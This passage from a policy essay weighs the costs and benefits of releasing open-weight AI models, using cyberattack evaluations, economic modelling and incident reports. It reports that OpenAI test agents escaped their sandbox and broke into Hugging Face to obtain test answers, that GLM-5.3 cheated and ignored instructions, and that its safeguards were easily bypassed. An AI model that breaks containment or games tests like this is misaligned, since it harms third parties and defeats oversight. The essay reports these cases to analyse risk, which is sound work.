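Gladstein says that authoritarian states, particularly China, already use AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. The secret police can get an open model on the same terms as a dissident, and the police also have data centres. The political theorist Langdon Winner took this view of computing in general in 1984. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarises his view as being that more powerful technologies "always serve the powerful first, best, and perhaps only". Foreign open weights may add little to China's power, because it can train its own models, but a poorer dictatorship that could never train one might gain a lot.

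A gatekeeper can sometimes refuse to help a government. Bove reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Duncan describes the disputed use as mass domestic surveillance. The people the government might have watched were third parties, and Anthropic's control over its models gave them some protection that an open release would have removed.

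But this protection depends on the company's goodwill, and it ends if the company gives in to the government. Hamilton notes that Elon Musk's company X complied when Turkey's leaders demanded that it censor some posts before an election.

### Who can run a large model

Even a well-meaning release may not reach the people it should help. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls weights "inert" without computers, engineers and further training. The largest open model from a Western laboratory, Inkling, has 975 billion weights, according to the Atlantic Council. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 490 gigabytes, some thirty times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop.

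Renting someone else's computer solves this but can bring back the problem of privacy. *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Micah Lee, 2026) describes Maple, a service that avoids this by running large open models inside a sealed part of the hardware that its own staff can't look into. Its Pro plan costs $20 a month, and it accepts Bitcoin, so a user may not need a bank card. The dissident would still have to trust the hardware and Maple's engineers, but if Maple shut down, another company could host the same weights. A closed model's owner could offer similar privacy if it chose to. Such privacy is a problem for third parties because the stranger planning to attack a hospital could have it too.

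Open weights also leave some power with the companies that make them. Tan and colleagues point out that well-funded private companies trained all of the strongest open models, and any of these companies could stop publishing. Users would keep the models they had, but these would gradually fall behind. In May 2025, one of Meta's small Llama models had about 6 million downloads a month, compared with 29,000 for OLMo, a similar model from a non-profit laboratory. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China's strategy of giving weights away and selling the technology around them creates another kind of dependence.

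### Accountable control

In the work that Hamilton draws on, Pettit lists three ways to reduce domination. Society can protect the powerless against the resources of the powerful, regulate how the powerful use those resources, or give the powerless new resources of their own. Publishing weights is an example of the third. It works for people who can use the model, such as the dissident with a good laptop, but it gives the woman awaiting surgery no say over what strangers do with their copies.

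For her, regulated gatekeepers may be better. A court can fine a provider or order it to explain a decision, but nobody can do that to thousands of unknown people holding copies of a file. Hamilton therefore recommends institutions through which citizens can challenge the companies' decisions. Some of these would be supranational, modeled on the European Union, because the companies work across borders.

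Tan and colleagues go further and propose that accountable public bodies host models, with public money paying to run them as well as train them. Open weights would be part of this system. Sweden, for example, trained a public model called GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT performed poorly in Nordic languages. Tan and colleagues accept that such bodies can be slow or controlled by special interests, but reply that well-governed institutions such as the physics laboratory CERN have avoided these problems.

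An elected government issued the June order by private letter, so public control is not automatically accountable. A public provider could do better by publishing its rules, giving reasons for refusals and allowing independent appeals. None of this would help Gladstein's dissident if her own government ran the service. She would need a service based abroad that required no bank card and kept no record of what she asked, or a model she could run herself.

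## What open release adds to what attackers can already do

Suppose an attacker uses a downloaded model to lock a hospital's records, and a woman's operation is cancelled as a result. How much the model's release harmed her depends on what the attacker would have done without it. He might have used an older tool, bought someone else's login to a hosted model, waited a few weeks for another laboratory to release a downloadable model, or given up. People who see open release as a threat to third parties tend to assume that many attackers would have given up. Those who blame only the attacker, or who fear gatekeepers more than open release, tend to assume that he would have found another way.

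### Counting only the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for settling such disputes. They adapted it from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. They were dissatisfied with research that described a danger without comparing it to anything. A study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, although anyone could already find the same information online. Their method has six steps, applied here to the hospital:

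1. **Name the threat.** Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone criminal after a ransom and a foreign intelligence service would attack the hospital in different ways.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Criminals were breaking into hospitals before these models existed, and programs that search for software flaws automatically are much older.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** The hospital may have several layers of protection, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and its suppliers may pay people who report flaws.
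4. **Estimate what open models add.** This is the marginal risk, and it depends on the two previous steps.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** They may be able to use the same models, or change their defences in other ways.
6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** These include guesses about how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will take them up.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues said that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger, though they did not call the studies wrong.

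They tentatively concluded that open models added little to one kind of cyber risk, the automatic discovery of software flaws, though they thought open image generators added a great deal to the danger of sexual deepfakes. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improvements in the models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved so much since then that the conclusion about cyber risk can't be assumed to hold in 2026.

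In the fourth step, an analyst can compare a release with the world as it is or with a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model through hosted access. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version would be safe. When someone asks a hosted model to look for flaws in hospital software, the provider can't easily tell whether that person works for the hospital.

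The method estimates a danger but is not enough to decide whether to publish, because it has no step for weighing the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding it. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### When every release looks minor

Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance each year of an attack that shuts it down. Ten laboratories then publish models one after another, and each model adds half a percentage point. Every laboratory can truthfully report that its model added only half a point to the existing risk, and no single release looks large enough to stop. After all ten, the hospital's patients face a 7% chance each year of a shutdown.

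Measuring a release against what attackers "can already do" is a problem because each public model becomes part of that baseline for the next laboratory. The problem is clearer if two laboratories publish equally capable models on the same day. Each can say that its own release made no difference because the other model was available, although the patients would have been safer if neither had published.

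Kapoor and colleagues' method can handle this because it lets the analyst choose a hypothetical baseline. The analyst could measure every release against the open models of a fixed date, or against a world in which no laboratory published models above a certain level of ability. Such a baseline is useful for judging whether the practice of publishing these models makes patients less free, and in that case all five points count. But for judging whether *this* laboratory made the woman less free, the right comparison is with what the stranger would have had without this laboratory, including everyone else's models.

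Both questions matter, but for different decisions. A laboratory deciding alone can affect only its own half point, while a government that could restrict all ten laboratories, or the ten acting by agreement, could affect all five points. A laboratory that says "someone else would have published it anyway" may be right about its own release, but that argument does not justify open release in general.

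### Four to seven months behind

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long an ability takes to reach open models after it first appears in closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest required ten or more years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that Z.ai published in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also a Chinese open model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months before V4-Pro came out.

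AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. One network has about 20 machines, and breaking all the way through it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

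AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep to a long plan. Nobody was defending the networks, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a hospital with an alert security team would be harder to break into than these scores suggest. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and a determined attacker might.

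The open models were also cheaper. A run of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though DeepSeek's attempts did not get as far. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so running a private copy could cost more or less.

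Both sides can cite the gap of a few months between closed and open models. Supporters of open release can argue that these abilities already existed and would soon have spread. Critics can reply that the stranger could not freely use the closed models that had them. AISI sees the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can download the same ability. On that view, a release endangers the neighbour if it comes before her hospital has fixed its security flaws, and there is now less time to fix them.

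### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability resembled that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and fell well short of the strongest closed models.

| Model | Access | Score for building exploits | Hacking puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
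| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted, for selected defenders | 57.2% | 65.6% |

An exploit is code that turns a flaw into an attack. The exploit scores come from ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 recent flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty software and the fix, and earns points for how much control its exploit gives an attacker. The test therefore measures how well a model can attack a known flaw. The neighbour faces a similar danger if a supplier has published a fix and her hospital hasn't installed it.

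The table compares the models' full abilities, which CAISI measured by testing the closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. The public versions had those safeguards on. For someone planning a crime, a hosted model's advantage over a downloaded one may therefore be smaller than these scores suggest, and the downloaded model may even be more useful.

Open models soon improved. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised for late July, scored 32% on ExploitBench in tests by CAISI. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not reach full code execution, where an attacker can run any code on the machine, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20. An exploit that gets most of the way to full code execution may do the hospital no harm, so the next small improvement in open models could matter far more than the last.

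GLM-5.3 followed about a month later, after Z.ai's short delay, and could build complete exploits by itself. In Anthropic's September tests, which Fasano and colleagues described, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and within five months anyone could download a model nearly as good at this task.

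Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and officials think GLM-5.3 is dangerous, so its results need support from other sources. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, in an assessment published on September 17, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. CAISI is part of a government that had been considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

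The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models. Counting a single success as completion is also generous, since an attacker who fails several times may alert the victim. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it sometimes cheated. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the model solved the problem it was set when they interpret a test score.

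Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so anyone with enough skill, data and computing power could have tried to improve them in the same way. Few criminals could have done so, but some governments could. The marginal risk of a release therefore includes what the most capable attackers can later make from it, which makes that risk harder to estimate than the July tests implied.

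The release dates also indicate how long one laboratory could delay attackers by withholding a model. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each became the best open model for hacking, roughly four to six weeks apart. If Moonshot alone had withheld Kimi K3, attackers would have waited about a month longer for something better than GLM-5.2. If every laboratory had stopped releasing stronger open models after GLM-5.2, the delay could have been much longer.

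### Which attackers gain

An open release adds little to what sophisticated attackers can do to the hospital, because they can get a comparable model elsewhere or manage without one. An intelligence service, for example, might train its own model, steal the weights of a closed one, or employ people who can write exploits themselves. Opportunistic attackers act only when access is cheap and easy, so a release may determine whether they attack at all.

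Low prices matter mainly to opportunistic attackers who want to try thousands of small targets. Anthropic says that Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to the French AI news site Le Fil IA (2026). Somebody hoping for a large ransom is unlikely to give up because an attempt costs $85 instead of $20. But a village clinic may have been safe because breaking in wasn't worth a skilled person's time, and it loses that protection when the work costs a few dollars.

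An attacker who downloads a model's weights also needs computers to run it and software that lets it act. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips when testing it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made this argument in an essay after Anthropic announced Mythos. He said critics wrongly assumed that having the weights was enough, according to *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, 4o4-ai's summary of the essay. But renting data-centre chips is an ordinary purchase, and once somebody packages the software, less skilled people can use it.

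Privacy may matter more to an attacker than a lower price. Saxe's main worry, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, is that criminals can look for unknown flaws "in the shadows" and run long scams with hardly any human effort. An attacker with a private copy can take as long as they like without being noticed or cut off. On this argument, GLM-5.2 could add to the danger even though better closed models existed, and the gap of four to seven months doesn't measure what it added. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported early signs of criminal interest within days of the model's release.

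Another, simpler baseline is what people can do without these models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers already find many similar flaws without them. For the woman on the surgical list, this means some attacks would have succeeded anyway. It doesn't show how many, because copying a model is easier than finding a skilled researcher.

How much GLM-5.3 added thus depends on the comparison:

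| What the attacker would have had instead | What GLM-5.3 added |
| --- | --- |
| Human skill and older tools | Speed, low cost, and ability that many attackers lacked |
| GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 | Complete exploits, more often |
| A hosted closed model | Often no greater ability, but privacy and no risk of losing access |
| A similar open model soon afterwards | The same abilities, some weeks or months earlier |

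### The attacks of autumn 2026

Tests measure what a model can do for an attacker, not whether attackers have used it that way. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions a common argument for caution: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and no catastrophe followed its launch. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model with safeguards, so the lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about what happens when anyone can run a similar model privately.

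By November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

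The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the timing alone doesn't show that the release caused it. The NCSC said that attackers were combining automated tools either with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted ones. Attackers who buy someone else's login are using a model that its developer never published, so their attacks are evidence of how gatekeeping fails and shouldn't be counted as harm from open weights. The overall rise reported by the NCSC doesn't separate these attacks from those that used open models.

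A provider that discovers a resold account can close it and may have records that help the police find the buyer, but neither remedy works against a private copy of the model.

The NCSC also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This fits the idea that AI has mainly made existing kinds of attack worth attempting more often. But the patients of a badly protected hospital don't choose its security practice, and they miss their operations whether or not the attack is novel.

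Lambert's October 2026 article *The cyber risk discourse is broken* found little public evidence of grave attacks tied to GLM-5.3. This is a fair objection to treating Anthropic's test results as a record of damage. But attackers seldom announce which model they used, victims may never find out, and a private copy leaves no record with its developer. There would therefore be little public evidence whether open models had caused few attacks or many that nobody could trace.

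In late October, people began to speak of "Black October" after a run of serious flaws came to light in widely used software. Lambert (2026), who also had doubts, described this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize". Lambert's best guess was that defenders had stepped up work to fix the internet, and that reports of overstretched emergency teams were a sign of "the system working".

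The number of newly disclosed flaws can rise while patients become safer, because a disclosure is not an attack and the person who found the flaw may have been trying to fix it. Patients may also become less safe for a time, since each published fix shows attackers where to look. ExploitBench tests how well a model can use that kind of clue.

Lists of disasters also need careful reading. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) compares the public's mood with that of the weeks before the Covid lockdowns and lists recent incidents, including the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The list also includes flights grounded by a router upgrade, which was not an attack. The paper doesn't tie the incidents to open models. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency firms have a long history of thefts, so another one is weak evidence that AI has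 caused new harm.

### From attacks to lost options

On the strictest negative view of freedom, patients lose freedom only when an attack actually stops them from having surgery, so the tests don't show that any patient has lost freedom. For Oberdiek and Ferretti, a real increase in the chance of an attack already matters, so the tests are more direct evidence. The tests support the claim that more people could attack a hospital with an unfixed flaw in September 2026 than in May. They don't show how much more likely an attack became, because that depends on how many of those people wanted to attack and what they would have used otherwise.

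The number of attacks that use an open model can be much larger than the number caused by its release, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 attackers use an open model against hospitals in a year, and 20 of them each succeed in closing one. Without the model, 50 of the attackers would have used resold hosted access and succeeded at the same rate, closing 10 hospitals. Another 30 would have used older tools, which work half as often, and closed 3. The remaining 20 would not have attacked. The release therefore caused 7 of the 20 closures. Attributing all 20 to the release would overstate its effect nearly threefold, while assuming that attackers always find another way would miss the 7 it caused.

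If another laboratory would have published an equally good model four months later, the number of closures attributable to this laboratory falls from 7 to between 2 and 3, though the patients in those hospitals lost just as much.

To replace the invented figures with real ones, a study would have to start from a sample of attacks chosen without regard to whether AI was involved. For each attack, investigators would need to establish:

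- which model the attacker used, if any, and whether he ran a private copy, rented one from a hosting company or used somebody's account with a closed provider;
- which parts of the attack the model carried out, and whether he had managed them before without it;
- what other models and tools he could have got at the time, and at what price;
- what the attack did to people outside the organisation, such as how many operations it cancelled and for how long.

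Evidence about which models attackers used will be uneven. Closed providers can search their records for misuse, so their reports will tend to reveal attacks that used hosted models. To identify attacks that used private copies of open models, investigators would need seized computers, captured attack software or the attackers' own messages. A study that relied on providers' reports would therefore undercount attacks that used open models, while one that relied on seized computers would miss attackers in countries where the police can't seize them.

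Timing could help answer the harder question of what attackers would have done without GLM-5.3. Researchers could identify flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit but earlier open models could not, and see when attacks using those flaws increased. If some hosted models could already exploit the same flaws in the spring, a rise that began only after GLM-5.3's release would suggest that being able to download the model mattered. They would have to account for other changes that autumn, including the large number of newly disclosed flaws and closer attention from security teams.

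They could also track what attackers do after losing a tool, for instance when a provider closes a batch of resold accounts. If the same people are attacking again within days using an open model, then hosted and open models are close substitutes, and restricting only one of them will protect few patients. Criminals can take longer than that to recover. Lawfare reports that police disrupted Bumblebee, a program criminals used to install other malware on victims' computers, in May 2024, and that it had reappeared by October. A delay that long would give a hospital several months to install its fixes, even if every attacker eventually found a substitute.

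## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A delay of several months protects patients only if someone uses that time to fix their hospital's systems. If the hospital's security team was waiting for the same model, withholding it delays their work too. A release may prevent some attacks as well as cause others, so counting only the attacks it causes leaves out part of its effect on third parties.

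*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) combines both effects in one economic model, with equations for how soon each group gets a capability and how much good or harm follows. Commey chose the numbers to illustrate the reasoning and did not estimate them from data.

### Who has to wait

A laboratory has finished a dual-use model and must decide how to release it. Its choice affects sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. The defenders are a scattered population of security teams, software maintainers and other organisations, many of them short of money. The laboratory has four options:

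| Policy | What the laboratory does | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled access | Hosts the model and decides who may use it | Price or eligibility rules shut out some defenders |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders an early copy, then publishes the weights | The selected defenders may not finish their work in time |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with refusals switched on | Skilled attackers remove the refusals, which also get in the way of honest users |
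| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once, with few refusals | Nothing discourages casual misuse |

Someone who can't get the withheld model might steal it, train a copy on its answers, buy access through a middleman or wait for a rival's release. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The group's average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

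An open release helps only those who would otherwise still be waiting for access to the model. If the model adds *q* to the capability of anyone who has it, the release raises a group's expected capability at time *t* by q × e^(−λt), where e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would otherwise still be waiting.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year | What release adds at one year | What release adds at two years |
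| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Opportunistic attackers with no substitute | About 0% | Nearly q | Nearly q |

Withholding the model therefore favours sophisticated attackers over defenders if and only if those attackers find substitutes faster. Commey proves this for use over the whole future, with later years discounted. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35 a year, sophisticated attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years' use of a substitute on average, and defenders get 1.90. With the same rates of finding substitutes, defenders would still find one first about 42% of the time.

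Attackers are not obviously faster than defenders at finding substitutes for a withheld model. An intelligence service can steal a model's weights and a hospital can't. But a hospital can open an account with a hosted provider under its own name, while a criminal has to get round the provider's checks. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and sophisticated attackers at 0.2. Release then adds 0.82q to the attackers after one year and 0.22q to the defenders, so withholding the model holds back attackers more than defenders, as its supporters hope.

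Even at the original rates, the defenders' lead depends on the model being equally useful to both sides. In the main calculation, Commey makes it slightly more useful to attackers (1.10 against 0.95), which shrinks the one-year gains to 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, about twice as much as defenders. How much that matters depends on how many of them there are and how much damage each can do. Beginners may still bungle an attack even with a powerful model, and a good security team may use the same model to protect thousands of people.

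### How the ranking shifts

Commey ranks the four policies by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from attacks and a penalty for releases that nobody can recall. With the main set of numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year limit set in the calculation.

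Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. The table shows the share of combinations in which controlled access was best, taking each assumption in turn at the lowest and highest quarter of its range.

| Assumption | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
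| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| How fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Losses if controlled access itself fails, for instance through a break-in at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Wider benefits of release, such as privacy and competition | 31.5% | 6.5% |

The speed of sophisticated attackers, which gives the paper its title, affects the ranking of policies less than opportunistic misuse or the wider benefits do. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, controlled access rose from 18.3% to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right.

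The good result for safeguarded weights also depends on the safeguards deterring some people, and Commey's main calculation assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated attempts. The two figures measure different things, since some people give up at the first refusal without trying any technique, but 62% still looks high for a model like GLM-5.3.

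Commey does not expect laboratories to choose the best policy on their own. A laboratory that hosts its model keeps the subscription revenue and loses nothing when a defender it turned away is attacked. A laboratory that publishes its model may win customers for its other products, while the harm from misuse falls on third parties it does not insure.

### Gains and losses to different patients

Commey's calculation adds up everyone's welfare, so one person's gain can offset another's loss. Suppose a release helps the security teams of large city hospitals, where 10,000 patients are awaiting surgery. Each patient's chance of losing an operation to an attack falls from 3% to 2%. The release also makes it worthwhile for opportunistic attackers to target village clinics, which have no security teams, and the chance rises from 1% to 4% for each of their 2,000 patients. On average, 100 fewer city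 patients and 60 more village patients lose operations, so the sum favours release by 40 operations.

Someone who thinks each person has her own claim to freedom would start by comparing individuals. The release lowers each village patient's safety by three percentage points, while withholding it would lower each city patient's safety by only one. Nobody uses the city patients' gain to compensate the village patients. Unless open models help the villagers in some other way, the release also fails Hansson's test, which requires that the person at risk benefit from the wider practice.

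But the city patients have claims too. If the laboratory withholds the model, about 100 of them will miss operations that the model could have saved. A follower of Nozick can reply that the laboratory has a duty not to arm the villagers' attackers but no duty to rescue the city patients. Sen would count the attacks on both groups. So a belief in individual claims rules out simply adding up the operations, but it doesn't by itself settle whether to publish.

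The 0.50q that release adds to defenders has the same difficulty, because it is an average for a whole population, and a patient benefits only if someone is defending her hospital or the software it uses. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, as Commey notes, so a village clinic gains little directly from being allowed to download it. The clinic may still gain a good deal indirectly, if its software supplier uses the model to find flaws and the clinic installs the fixes. But an opportunistic attacker can choose a clinic that hasn't installed them.

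### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a defender who needed an open model. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of problems called ExploitGym, and had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The test environment gave them no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages, then used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face to get the test's answers, which they had inferred might be stored there.

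Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Customers were lucky in what the agents were looking for. Although the intrusion reached Hugging Face's internal systems, the only customer content it touched was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the security team first gave the attack records to hosted commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the records had to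 leave the company. With that model, the team did in hours what would usually have taken days.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, an advocate of open models, called this "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier". In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm mainly depending on how people use it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security.

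Hugging Face was more careful and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. That advice doesn't strictly require open release. Commey suggests that a provider could give an approved organisation a private copy, or offer an emergency mode in which identified investigators can submit real attack records. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the attack.

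Programmes of this kind suit people who know in advance that they will need them. A school or a small manufacturer may not think about investigating intrusions until it discovers one. It can use a published model without anyone's approval, but it needs the machines and someone who can use them. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, had the machines and the skilled staff to do this.

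The incident also can't show how much difference GLM-5.2 made, since nobody ran the same investigation without it. The attackers were a laboratory's own models, running with weakened safeguards, rather than customers of a hosted model or people who had downloaded one. The case therefore provides evidence of how open weights can help a defender, but almost none of how much they help attackers.

### Ten thousand flaws to fix

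Project Glasswing was an attempt to get the defensive benefit without open release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May 22 the company and these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rates as high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

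One flaw was in wolfSSL, encryption software on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker convincingly imitate a bank's website. The software's developers have since fixed the flaw. The right small group of defenders can therefore protect a very large number of third parties. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

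Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and far fewer flaws had been fixed than found. Besides its partners' software, Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

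Anthropic gives reasons to expect better. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Companies repairing their own code were also much quicker. In three weeks, customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That result is also evidence against the idea that defenders' greatest need is the most powerful model, and many of them may benefit more from another programmer.

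How quickly defenders fix flaws can decide which side gains as models improve. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. To illustrate, suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders have the same model, and each side independently finds the same share of the flaws. The dangerous flaws are those that attackers have found and defenders have not fixed.

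| Share of flaws that each side finds | Dangerous flaws if defenders fix everything they find | Dangerous flaws if they fix 14% of what they find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 46 |
| 90% | 9 | 79 |

If defenders fix everything they find, a good enough model eventually makes the program safer, because they will have fixed nearly every flaw that attackers could use. The last column uses the early repair rate for open-source projects, 75 out of 530 (14%). At that rate, each improvement in the model makes the program less safe. The long-run rate is surely higher, and new code brings new flaws, but users' safety depends at least as much on repairs as on the model.

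Commey's formula for a defender-first window makes the same point about time. A window succeeds if the selected defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey sets μ at 2.5, so a typical defender takes about five months to finish repairs. With λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, a two-week window like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3 succeeds about 9% of the time. A five-month window, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, succeeds 55% of the time, and a full year 70%. No window succeeds more than 72% of the time, because some attackers will find a substitute before the defenders finish. For the same reason, the gap of four to seven months that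 AISI measured helps only to the extent that people make repairs during it.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the restrictions on Mythos are excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. Lawfare likewise calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on better defences. They may be right about the long run, but the wolfSSL flaw is a reason to care about the short run too, because wolfSSL's developers could fix it before anyone could download a model as capable as the one that found it. We can't tell from Glasswing how many more flaws a wider group of defenders would have fixed in those five months, or how many flaws attackers would have exploited first.

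### Why biology may be different

A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Meanwhile, the disease spreads without further effort from whoever released it. If infections double every week, one case becomes more than a million in twenty weeks.

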